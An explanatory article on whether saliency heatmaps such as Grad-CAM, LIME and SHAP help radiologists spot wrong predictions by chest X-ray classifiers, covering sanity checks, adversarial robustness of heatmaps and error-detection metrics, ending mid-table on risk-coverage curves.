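# Do saliency heatmaps show when a medical imaging model is right or wrong?

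## What is a saliency heatmap, and why might it reveal a wrong prediction?

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay on a medical image that marks how strongly each part of the image counts towards a computer model's output. Diagnostic software often shows one beside the model's answer. A radiologist who opens a chest X-ray may see the word "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall), a probability, and a red patch near the top of one lung. The heatmap is partly meant as a safeguard. If the red patch is on the patient's shoulder instead, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the answer. Most of the evidence on whether this safeguard works comes from chest X-rays.

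### From image to flag

The models behind these overlays are image classifiers, which are neural networks trained on a large set of labeled images. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings, or weights, until its outputs fit the labels. A chest X-ray classifier takes one image and gives a score for each finding, which is a single abnormality such as pneumothorax or an enlarged heart. Several scores can be high at once, because a patient can have several findings. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two such classifiers. One was a convolutional network (DenseNet-121), which passes small filters over the image. The other was a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. Both took X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels and gave 14 scores.

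A score only becomes a decision through a threshold. Write *p* for the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *t* for the threshold of that finding. If *p* is above *t*, the model flags the finding. Developers choose *t* on images that they have kept out of training, and it need not be one half. Chapagai and colleagues chose the value with the best F1, a measure that balances the share of flags that are right against the share of present findings that the model flags. They then measured the distance between score and threshold as a margin:

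margin = logit(*p*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With a threshold of 0.2, a score of 0.3 gives a margin of about 0.54, and a score of 0.9 gives about 3.58. Scores below the threshold give negative margins. The margin's absolute value is one common measure of the model's confidence, so a score of 0.3 is a low-confidence flag.

Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding is one decision, and it can turn out in four ways.

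| | Finding present | Finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags it** | Correct flag (true positive) | Wrong flag (false positive) |
| **Model does not flag it** | Missed finding (false negative) | Correct negative (true negative) |

Wrong flags are common even for models that perform respectably. At the hospital that supplied the training data, both of Chapagai and colleagues' models scored an X-ray with a given finding higher than one without it about 84% of the time, averaged across findings. Yet between 47% and 66% of their flags were wrong, depending on the model and the hospital. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Readers would therefore benefit considerably from being able to tell the two apart.

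Missed findings are harder to catch this way. A program can compute a heatmap for a finding the model did not flag, but if the software shows heatmaps only for flagged findings, the reader has no heatmap to inspect.

### How software produces a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used methods in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas (2026). A convolutional network reduces the image to a coarse grid with many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In the DenseNet-121 above, the grid has 10 by 10 cells and 1,024 channels. Networks built like this one calculate the score for a finding from the values in the grid, and Grad-CAM uses the same values to make its map. For each channel, it calculates how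 much the score would change if the value in each cell rose slightly, and uses the average across cells as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels in each cell and discards negative totals. Software stretches the result over the X-ray so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM patches look large and soft.

Integrated Gradients assigns credit to each pixel. It starts from a reference image, often a black one, turns it into the X-ray in small steps, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel at each step. The credits sum to the difference between the X-ray's score and the reference image's score.

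LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, blanks out random selections of them, and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these scores, in which each patch's weight estimates how much it contributed to the model's score. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per heatmap. The heatmap can depend on settings such as how the program divides the image into patches.

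SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are parts of the image and the winnings are the model's score. SHAP gives each part a value equal to its average contribution to the score across the possible combinations of the other parts. Nobody can compute this exactly for a whole X-ray, so programs estimate it. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other X-rays as the background for comparison and 100 random samples per heatmap.

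Since these methods define importance differently, two of them can mark different areas for the same prediction. Durak and colleagues warn radiologists not to choose the map that fits their own expectation, because that would be confirmation bias and would defeat the purpose of the check. They recommend going back to the validation data and raising the discrepancy with the vendor.

### Plausibility, faithfulness, correctness and generalisation

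People may mean several things when they call a heatmap "good". A heatmap is plausible if it agrees with where a clinician would expect the evidence to be. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of pneumonia, for which a plausible heatmap marks the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. Whether a single prediction is correct depends only on whether the finding is there. Generalisation is how well the model as a whole performs on patients and hospitals that were not in its training data.

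Plausibility is the only one of these properties that a reader can judge by looking at the heatmap. Durak and colleagues consider a plausible but unfaithful heatmap the more worrying kind of failure, because nobody can distinguish it from a faithful one by inspection. They cite a systematic review of studies published between 2016 and early 2021, which found 179 radiology studies that used some form of explanation for a deep learning model. Only one of them applied a formal measure of the explanation's quality. Lago and colleagues recently proposed a framework to supply such measures, and their demonstration shows that the properties are only loosely related. They ran a lesion detector on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion, and drew heatmaps with two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM matched the true lesion positions much better than Eigen CAM, although both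 explained the same detector, so plausibility depends partly on the drawing method. The heatmaps also changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Synthetic images with at most one lesion are an easy test, and results on real scans may well be less clear.

A plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong prediction. Suppose a model flags pneumonia and the heatmap highlights a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. A radiologist would look there too, but the patch is collapsed lung and the patient has no pneumonia. The flag is wrong, even though the heatmap is plausible and may be perfectly faithful to the model. Such cases do not seem to be rare. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps for wrong flags were usually about as plausible as those for correct ones, though their rough measure of plausibility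 was only how far a heatmap concentrates on the chest.

In the reverse case, a correct prediction comes with an implausible heatmap. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the disease. For example, doctors treat pneumothorax (air around the lung) with a chest drain, and some models have learned to rely on the drain. If a patient has a drain but still has air around the lung, such a model can correctly flag pneumothorax while the heatmap marks the drain. The heatmap accurately shows what the model used, even though the drain is not a plausible sign of the disease. A radiologist who rejected the prediction because of the heatmap would be making a mistake. The heatmap is still a reason to doubt that the model generalises, since it may fail on patients who don't have a drain yet.

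### The case for showing heatmaps to readers

A heatmap can expose a wrong prediction only if the model erred by relying on the wrong part of the image and the heatmap accurately marks that part. The reader must then notice the problem and overrule the model. Proponents expect this to happen often enough to matter. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a news report on an unfavourable test of the method, says heatmaps are meant to "pinpoint whether the tool is correctly focusing only on the relevant pieces" of an image. Some clinical practices already use heatmaps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

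Durak and colleagues write that if a model reaches the correct answer while focusing on the wrong part of the image, this "should raise an immediate red flag, regardless of its overall accuracy". They want radiologists to check whether each explanation shows the model attending to the correct region or to labels, artefacts and patient identifiers. They also list error detection among the reasons for explainability, but by this they mean that an explanation can help to find the source of a failure once a tool has produced an unexpected or incorrect result. Alerting a reader to an error is harder, and an explanation that helps to investigate a known error will not necessarily do it.

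The most broadly supported statement of the case is *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus guideline written on behalf of 117 experts from 50 countries. It sets out 30 recommendations for trustworthy AI in health care and makes explainability one of six guiding principles. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues write that explainability lets users understand what a tool can and cannot do and "intervene when necessary". They also ask developers to build in human checks that can flag errors or implausible explanations, and to let users overrule the model. Their examples include heatmaps for clinicians.

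The guideline is more cautious about explanations than this summary of its principles suggests. Lekadir and colleagues first ask developers to settle with users whether a tool needs explanations at all. They consider explanations critical for diagnosis but unnecessary for outlining an organ or lesion. They also warn that users may over-rely on the model's decision, and that explanations can make them unreasonably confident in a result. For tools in clinical use, the guideline "highly recommends" 26 of its 30 practices, one of which covers calibrated estimates of the model's uncertainty. It only "recommends" the other four, including the evaluation of explanations with end users. All 30 practices passed the final vote with less than 5% disagreement, which shows what experts think developers should do but isn't evidence that explanations expose errors.

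### The objection from individual patients

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that explanations of this kind cannot give assurance about decisions for individual patients. They reviewed the techniques then available and described cases where they fail. They advised hospitals to rely instead on rigorous validation, using data from the place where the model was built and from elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

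The disagreement is smaller than the title of their paper implies. Ghassemi is also a named author on the preprint of the guideline from Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), which asks for external validation as well. Durak and colleagues call explanations a tool for oversight, not proof that a prediction is correct. The remaining dispute is whether a heatmap should change a radiologist's mind about a particular case. Validation doesn't settle this either, because it can show that 40% of a model's pneumonia flags are wrong at a given hospital but not which ones. A radiologist with one flagged X-ray needs evidence about that X-ray, which the argument against heatmaps does not supply.

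Every prediction comes with a confidence score, which is the obvious thing to check for signs of an error. Durak and colleagues point out that this probability expresses how strongly the model favours an answer, and that a model can give a high probability to a wrong one. A second signal might therefore help.

### Three public collections of chest X-rays

To test whether heatmaps reveal wrong predictions, researchers need X-rays for which they know the right answer. Most of these X-rays come from three public datasets.

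NIH ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Software extracted the labels for 14 findings from the radiology reports. Such labels contain errors, so some flags that count as wrong on this dataset are probably right.

CheXpert's X-rays come from Stanford Hospital. The 234 in its validation set were labeled by the consensus of three radiologists, and the 668 in its test set by the consensus of five. Radiologists have also outlined the abnormalities on many of these images, so a heatmap can be compared directly with an expert's outline.

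VinDr-CXR comes from two hospitals in Hanoi. Five radiologists agreed on the labels for each of the 3,000 X-rays in its test set, and 774 of those X-rays have boxes marking where the findings are. All of its patients are adults who were X-rayed from back to front, whereas most of the CheXpert images with a recorded view were taken from front to back. A model trained on the NIH images therefore has to work with different patients, equipment and imaging practices in the other two datasets, much as a commercial product does when a new hospital installs it.

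When the correct diagnoses are known, we can test whether a heatmap helps distinguish right predictions from wrong ones beyond what the model's predicted label and confidence already tell us. For example, a model might flag two X-rays for pneumonia with the same confidence, one correctly and one wrongly. The predicted label and confidence are identical, so they can't distinguish the two cases, but the heatmaps might.

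## What can a heatmap show that the model's score does not?

A program computes a heatmap from the image, the model's weights and the finding to be explained. It does not use the true label, which nobody knows when a patient's X-ray arrives. Any information the heatmap holds about correctness therefore comes from the same image and weights as the prediction, so it is not a second opinion in the way that a CT scan or another radiologist's reading would be.

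The heatmap could still be useful, because the score leaves out a lot of information. For one X-ray, the last grid of the DenseNet-121 described above holds 102,400 numbers. Grad-CAM condenses them into a heatmap of 100 cells, and the score for a finding is one number. Two flags with the same score can have quite different heatmaps, and that difference might be related to which flag is wrong. For networks of this kind, a short calculation separates the information a heatmap adds from what is already in the score.

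### How the heatmap adds up to the score

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) derived the relation for convolutional networks that end in two steps. The network first averages each channel over all the cells of its last grid. It then multiplies each average by a weight for the finding and adds the results together with a constant, the bias. DenseNet-121 ends this way, but Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from some older networks that did not, which usually lowered classification performance by 1–2%.

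Let the grid have *H* rows and *W* columns. Write *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*) for the value of channel *k* in row *u* and column *v*, *w*ₖ for that channel's weight, and *b* for the bias. Let *z* be the score before the network converts it to the scale from 0 to 1, so that *z* = logit(*p*). Then

*z* = *b* + (1/*HW*) Σₖ *w*ₖ Σᵤ,ᵥ *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can add up the weighted channels inside each cell first. The result is the class activation map:

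*M*(*u*,*v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*).

Adding up the cells of this map gives back the score:

Σᵤ,ᵥ *M*(*u*,*v*) = *HW*(*z* − *b*).

Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map. A small increase in channel *k* in any cell changes *z* by *w*ₖ/*HW* per unit. Grad-CAM averages this rate over all the cells to get the channel's weight, so the weight is also *w*ₖ/*HW*. The Grad-CAM heatmap is therefore *M* divided by *HW*, with negative cells set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays from the NIH dataset. After they corrected for the factor *HW*, the two calculations agreed to within 0.00002 on maps with a peak value of 31.25.

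A grid with two rows and two columns is enough to see what follows. Take *b* = 0 and two X-rays with these class activation maps:

| | X-ray A | X-ray B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sum of the cells | 4 | 4 |
| *z* = sum / 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both X-rays get a score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%. The total evidence in each heatmap gives the same information as the score, but the heatmap also shows where the evidence is. All the evidence for X-ray A comes from one corner, while the evidence for X-ray B is spread evenly across the image. Whether a radiologist would find A's heatmap plausible depends on what is in that corner, but the score would be the same either way.

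X-rays with different total scores can produce the same displayed heatmap. Suppose a third X-ray has 8 and −4 in its top row and zeros below, and a fourth has 8 and three zeros. Their scores are 1 and 2, or 73% and 88%, but Grad-CAM drops the negative cell and draws the same picture for both. Software also usually scales the colours to each map's own range, so a faint map and a strong one can look alike. Neither problem matters much to a reader who also has the score, and the heatmap can still add information about location that the score lacks.

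### Why the calculation does not settle the matter

Early evidence suggested that the location of bright areas in these maps is more than noise. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on photographs labeled with the object but not its location, and drew boxes around the bright areas of its maps. With five guesses per photograph, the network failed to name and box the object 37.1% of the time, compared with 34.2% for an older network that had learned from boxes.

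The location of a heatmap's highlights also gives the reader information that the model's confidence does not. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and compared this with the model's confidence. Among flags, the two were nearly unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.15 for both of their models. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the cases in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.)

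The algebra doesn't show whether this extra information helps tell right predictions from wrong ones. If a model flags pneumothorax because of a marker at the edge of the film, a heatmap can show that the evidence is in the wrong place. But a confident wrong flag needs strong evidence for the finding, and Chapagai and colleagues point out that this evidence lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct flag. Which kind of mistake is more common depends on the model and the patients, so only a count of right and wrong predictions can settle the question. In their own count, location revealed little about errors.

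The equation also fails for models without the averaging step, such as the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained. That model adds one extra element, the class token, to its 400 image patches. The class token gathers information from the patches as they pass through the layers together, and the last layer computes the score from the class token alone. A patch can influence the score directly through the class token or indirectly by changing other patches, and these influences do not simply add up. Chapagai and colleagues still computed a Grad-CAM map from the patches, just before the last step at which the patches and the token exchange information. That map shows how the score would respond to small changes at that point, but its cells need not sum to the score.

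This may make Grad-CAM less reliable for explaining transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) bases an audit on the hypothesis that an explanation method's faithfulness is limited by how closely the method matches the way the model reaches a decision. This hypothesis would predict that Grad-CAM suits a DenseNet better than a vision transformer, but the paper studies images of semiconductor wafers, so the idea needs separate testing on X-rays.

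### Do heatmaps depend on what the model has learned?

The area a heatmap highlights can help diagnose a model only if the heatmap reflects that model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They drew a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and drew the heatmap again for the same image. They replaced the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. Random weights hold no information about the task, so a heatmap that hardly changes must come mostly from the image.

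When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers, Grad-CAM's maps changed as they should. So did those of the plain gradient, which marks each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the score. Several other popular methods did badly. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

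The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how one compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, so anyone comparing the old and new maps by eye could have taken both for reasonable explanations. Yet the rank correlation between their signed pixel values fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between that pixel and the same pixel in the reference image, so the image's structure remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

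Later work showed that these verdicts depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed because it marked the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method that passes or fails on photographs will therefore not necessarily do the same on X-rays.

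Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran the test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021). They trained networks on 8,646 images for pneumothorax and 12,039 for pneumonia, and tested eight heatmap methods. They compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with nothing in common. A method passed if randomising the whole network made its maps differ more from the originals than the maps of two unrelated X-rays usually differ from each other. Five of the eight failed for pneumothorax and two failed for pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed for both, although it had failed the earlier test on photographs.

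Two studies from 2026 applied the test to newer X-ray models. Chapagai and colleagues randomised only the last layer's weights and compared Grad-CAM maps for 200 NIH X-rays. The mean rank correlation with the original maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the vision transformer. Randomising the network's last block as well gave −0.006 and 0.154, respectively. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on three models trained on VinDr-CXR. Their DenseNet-121 narrowly failed, with a correlation of 0.512. The correlation was 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, and −0.164 for Swin-B, a type of vision transformer.

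| Study | Heatmap method | Model and images | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Inception v3, photographs | Pass |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Guided Backpropagation | Inception v3, photographs | Fail |
| Arun and colleagues | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | Inception v3, two X-ray datasets | Pass on both |
| Arun and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | Inception v3, two X-ray datasets | Fail on both |
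| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM | DenseNet-121, NIH | Pass (0.030) |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16, NIH | Pass (−0.125) |
| Zain and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | DenseNet-121, VinDr-CXR | Marginal fail (0.512) |

Grad-CAM passes in every case, while Integrated Gradients has trouble on X-rays, as it did on the bird. The figures 0.030 and 0.512 don't come from a controlled comparison, because the two DenseNets learned from different hospitals' images and the researchers used different heatmap methods. The choice of method doesn't fully explain the gap, since Integrated Gradients gave very different figures for Zain and colleagues' three models.

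Grad-CAM's pass on DenseNet-121 is also less impressive than it looks, because the formula for the map includes the last layer's weights *w*ₖ, and replacing them with random numbers almost inevitably scrambles the map. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* describes the test as the minimum requirement for a method to be measuring the model at all, which seems right. Full faithfulness is a much stricter standard. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful heatmap as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Researchers usually test this by deleting the marked regions and measuring how far the score falls. The result depends on the size of the deleted pieces and what replaces them, so there is no single agreed figure for how faithful a heatmap is.

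### What happens after retraining or a tiny change to the image

Arun and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps stay similar when a network is retrained. They trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the heatmaps for the same X-rays. For pneumothorax, the average similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643 depending on the heatmap method, and Grad-CAM fell below 0.5. Two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax directly agreed much better, at 0.976. Heatmap agreement was higher for pneumonia, ranging from 0.270 to 0.836. Agreement was mostly lower between two different types of network than between two of the same type, and no method reached 0.5 for pneumothorax.

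Two networks with similar accuracy may rely on different parts of the image, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ, so low agreement does not prove that the heatmaps are unfaithful. Arun and colleagues accept that they need not match. Low agreement is still a practical problem for radiologists, because whether a given X-ray comes with a suspicious heatmap may depend on which of several equally good training runs produced the vendor's model.

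High agreement can also mislead. Of the eight methods, XRAI was the most repeatable and matched the radiologists' outlines best. It builds on Integrated Gradients but assigns importance to whole regions of the image. On a scale where 1 is perfect, XRAI scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, against 0.404 for a network trained to draw outlines. Using the average of all the outlines for every patient scored 0.142, which was as good as or better than the other seven methods. Yet XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Part of its consistency probably comes from the image, which stays the same when the weights change. The weights still mattered somewhat, because XRAI matched the outlines better with a trained network than with a random one.

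A heatmap can change little even when the model's prediction is reversed. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) trained two convolutional networks to recognise five findings on CheXpert X-rays, and tested seven heatmap methods on 202 X-rays. In one experiment, they used a program to search for tiny pixel changes that would reverse a network's prediction but leave the heatmap unchanged. The networks scored an X-ray with a finding above one without it 88% of the time on the original images, but 5% of the time or less on the altered ones. The heatmaps for the altered images had an average similarity of at least 0.76 to the original heatmaps. For one X-ray, the predicted probability of atelectasis (collapsed lung) dropped from 67.1% to 2% with little visible change in the heatmaps.

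In the other experiment, the program kept the prediction the same but moved the heatmap toward a square in the top right corner, unrelated to any of the findings. The networks' accuracy stayed at 88%, while the heatmaps' similarity to the originals fell to 0.54 or lower. Grad-CAM's heatmaps matched the square somewhat less closely than those of the other methods, with a similarity of 0.65, but they had also moved well away from the originals.

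Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation, across images, between how much the prediction changed and how much the heatmap changed. This prediction-saliency correlation would be 1 if larger changes in one always came with proportionally larger changes in the other. The highest value was 0.26 when the program attacked the prediction and 0.13 when it attacked the heatmap.

A model's prediction can drop sharply while the heatmap on the screen stays the same. If the prediction falls from 67.1% to 2%, *z* falls by about 4.6. In a DenseNet with the usual averaging step, the average cell of the class activation map must fall by the same amount, so the full map must change. The heatmap on the screen can still look the same because it omits negative cells and shows only relative strength, and a reader who looked only at the heatmap would then miss the change.

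These experiments show what can happen but not how often it does, because the program searched for the most damaging alterations, which ordinary X-rays do not contain. Zhang and colleagues also found the problem in a commercial vendor's prototype whose weights they did not know. Images they had altered using their own models lowered its performance by 8.6%, while its heatmaps remained very similar. They also showed two radiologists 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays and asked which image in each pair was altered. One radiologist was right for 44.8% of pairs and the other for 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the alterations are hard to see, but guessing would give about 50%, so the radiologist with the lower score may have noticed a difference and mistaken the original for the altered one. The mammogram tests by Lago and colleagues are the better guide to more ordinary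 changes, such as a lower radiation dose.

### Explanation methods disagree with each other

Different heatmap methods should broadly agree if they all reflect the same model's reasons for the same prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in 2026 on flags from up to 500 X-rays per hospital. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and correlated these measurements between methods. The ranges cover the three test sites.

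| Pair of methods | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.657 to 0.792 | 0.079 to 0.222 (both pairs with Grad-CAM) |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.063 to 0.454 (both pairs with LIME) | 0.079 to 0.222 (both pairs with Grad-CAM) |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.063 to 0.454 (both pairs with LIME) | 0.508 to 0.615 |

LIME is the outlier for the DenseNet, and Grad-CAM is the outlier for the transformer. Grad-CAM's weak result on the transformer is expected under Jia and colleagues' hypothesis, and Chapagai and colleagues relied on LIME and SHAP for that model instead. Even the higher correlations may overstate how well the methods agree, because two heatmaps can be equally concentrated on the chest and still mark opposite lungs.

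Some of the agreement between heatmaps also comes from methods that use similar calculations. In 2023, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared heatmaps from 20 networks that diagnosed glaucoma from photographs of the eye. Methods of the same type agreed most, especially those that trace gradients back to the pixels. Grad-CAM agreed poorly with the rest, and so did a method that covers parts of the image and records the effect. Two similar gradient-based heatmaps from a vendor are therefore not independent checks. Zhang and colleagues warn that several methods can give consistent heatmaps even when none of them is faithful to the prediction.

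### A faithful heatmap can explain a worthless prediction

Better methods may solve some of these problems, but another experiment by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not show whether a prediction is right. They shuffled the labels of their training images at random and trained networks until these reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks had memorised their training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. A perfectly faithful heatmap would accurately show which parts of each new image had driven the network's answer, but the answer would still be right only by luck.

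Someone investigating such a network would need faithful heatmaps. These might show that the network responds to scattered patches of background, which is a good reason to discard it. An unfaithful heatmap cannot support that conclusion, because it may reflect the image or the drawing method instead of the network.

A heatmap does not strictly have to be faithful to the model to help detect errors. For example, a heatmap that only traces edges ignores the model, but it could still give some warning of errors, because blurred X-rays have few sharp edges and models may well make more mistakes on them. However, it would not show why the model made those mistakes. Randomising the model's weights can show whether a heatmap depends on the model, but this test never uses the patient's diagnosis, so passing it is no evidence that the heatmap can be used to distinguish correct flags from wrong ones.

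## How can one test whether a heatmap detects errors?

A researcher runs a model on X-rays with known diagnoses, scores each prediction using only its heatmap, and checks whether correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones. If they do, the researcher still has to check whether combining the score with the model's confidence separates correct from wrong predictions better than confidence alone. Machine learning researchers call the general task of identifying a model's wrong predictions "failure detection".

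### From a heatmap to a number

Software must be able to calculate the score without knowing the diagnosis. Overlap with a radiologist's outline therefore won't do, because a new patient's X-ray comes without one. Chapagai and colleagues' measure of how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest meets this condition. They call it anatomical enrichment. A separate network outlines the lungs and heart, which define the chest region, and the program then calculates

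enrichment = (share of the heatmap that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

If the chest covers half the image and 90% of the heatmap falls on it, the enrichment is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If 70% of the heatmap falls on the chest, the enrichment is 1.4. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Otherwise, a tightly cropped X-ray would score higher even if the model behaved the same way.

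Any single number discards most of the heatmap, so if enrichment fails the test, another number taken from the same heatmaps might still pass.

The researcher should also decide before the analysis whether a high score should indicate a correct prediction or a wrong one, because choosing after seeing the results could make almost any score look slightly informative. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, specified beforehand that correct flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones.

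### The error-detection AUROC

The most common measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For error detection, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. To calculate it, compare every correct prediction with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct prediction scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs).

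Suppose a model makes five flags. The three correct ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.5. Pairing each correct flag with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct flag at 0.9 scores higher than both wrong flags, while those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than only the wrong flag at 0.5. The correct flag therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.67.

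An AUROC of 1 means that every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the score separates them no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to score higher, so the score is informative but in the opposite direction from the one intended. A classifier's own AUROC measures something different, which is how well it separates X-rays with a finding from those without it. A model can do well on that measure even if its errors are hard to detect.

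The error-detection AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a heatmap score does not have to be a probability. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrated this with 10,000 simulated predictions from two models that always gave the same answers. The first model's confidence equalled its chance of being right. The second model's confidence ranked the answers in the same order but always lay between 0.9 and 1, even for answers that were probably wrong. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, yet both had an error-detection AUROC of 0.82. Correcting a model's overconfidence can therefore make its probabilities more accurate without making its errors easier to find.

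### Why the comparison must be between flags

Flags and negative predictions are wrong at very different rates. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 made 262,008 decisions on the NIH test images. It flagged a finding in 19,862 of them, and about 64% of these flags were wrong. Only about 3.5% of the remaining decisions were missed findings. With these counts, a score that is 1 when the model does not flag a finding and 0 when it does has an error-detection AUROC of 0.79, even though it uses only the model's answer.

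A heatmap score could seem to detect errors only because heatmaps for flags look different from heatmaps for negative predictions. That difference wouldn't help the reader, who already knows whether the model flagged the finding. A test can avoid this problem by comparing correct flags with wrong flags and, in a separate analysis, missed findings with correct negatives.

Comparing flags with flags removes only part of the problem, because the name of the finding also carries information. Imagine a model that flags two findings, A and B, with these results:

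| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Heatmap score of every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding A** | 90 | 10 | 1.8 |
| **Finding B** | 10 | 90 | 1.4 |

Within finding A, correct and wrong flags all have the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The same is true within finding B. For either finding, the heatmap score would not help a radiologist tell whether a flag is correct.

Pooling the two findings gives 100 correct and 100 wrong flags, which form 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong flag. In 8,100 pairs, the correct flag comes from A and the wrong one from B, so the correct flag scores higher. Another 1,800 pairs come from within a single finding and are ties, which count as half. In the last 100 pairs, the correct flag comes from B and the wrong one from A, so the wrong flag scores higher. The pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90.

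That would only separate A from B, though it would look like an excellent error detector. Someone who knew that 90% of A's flags and 10% of B's are right could do equally well without a heatmap. Something similar could easily happen on real X-rays, since findings differ in how concentrated their heatmaps are and how often the model gets them right. Chapagai and colleagues found a milder case in Hanoi, where the enrichment of their DenseNet's flags had a pooled AUROC of 0.618 but a median AUROC of 0.53 within individual findings.

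Researchers should therefore report results for each finding as well as the pooled result. However, some findings have few flags, which makes their results less precise. Chapagai and colleagues required at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags for each finding at a site, and the 95% confidence intervals were still typically about 0.2 wide. The pooled result is more precise and describes what would happen if a hospital applied one cut-off to all findings, but it can change at another hospital simply because the mix of findings is different.

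### The risk-coverage curve

The AUROC does not show how many errors would remain if a hospital acted on the score. A risk-coverage curve does. Start with the flag that has the highest score, add the others in descending order, and calculate the error rate among the flags kept so far. "Coverage" is the share of flags kept, and "risk" is the share of those that are wrong. For the five flags in the earlier example, the curve has these points:

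| Flags kept | Coverage | Lowest score kept | Wrong flags kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.7 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 1 | 25% |
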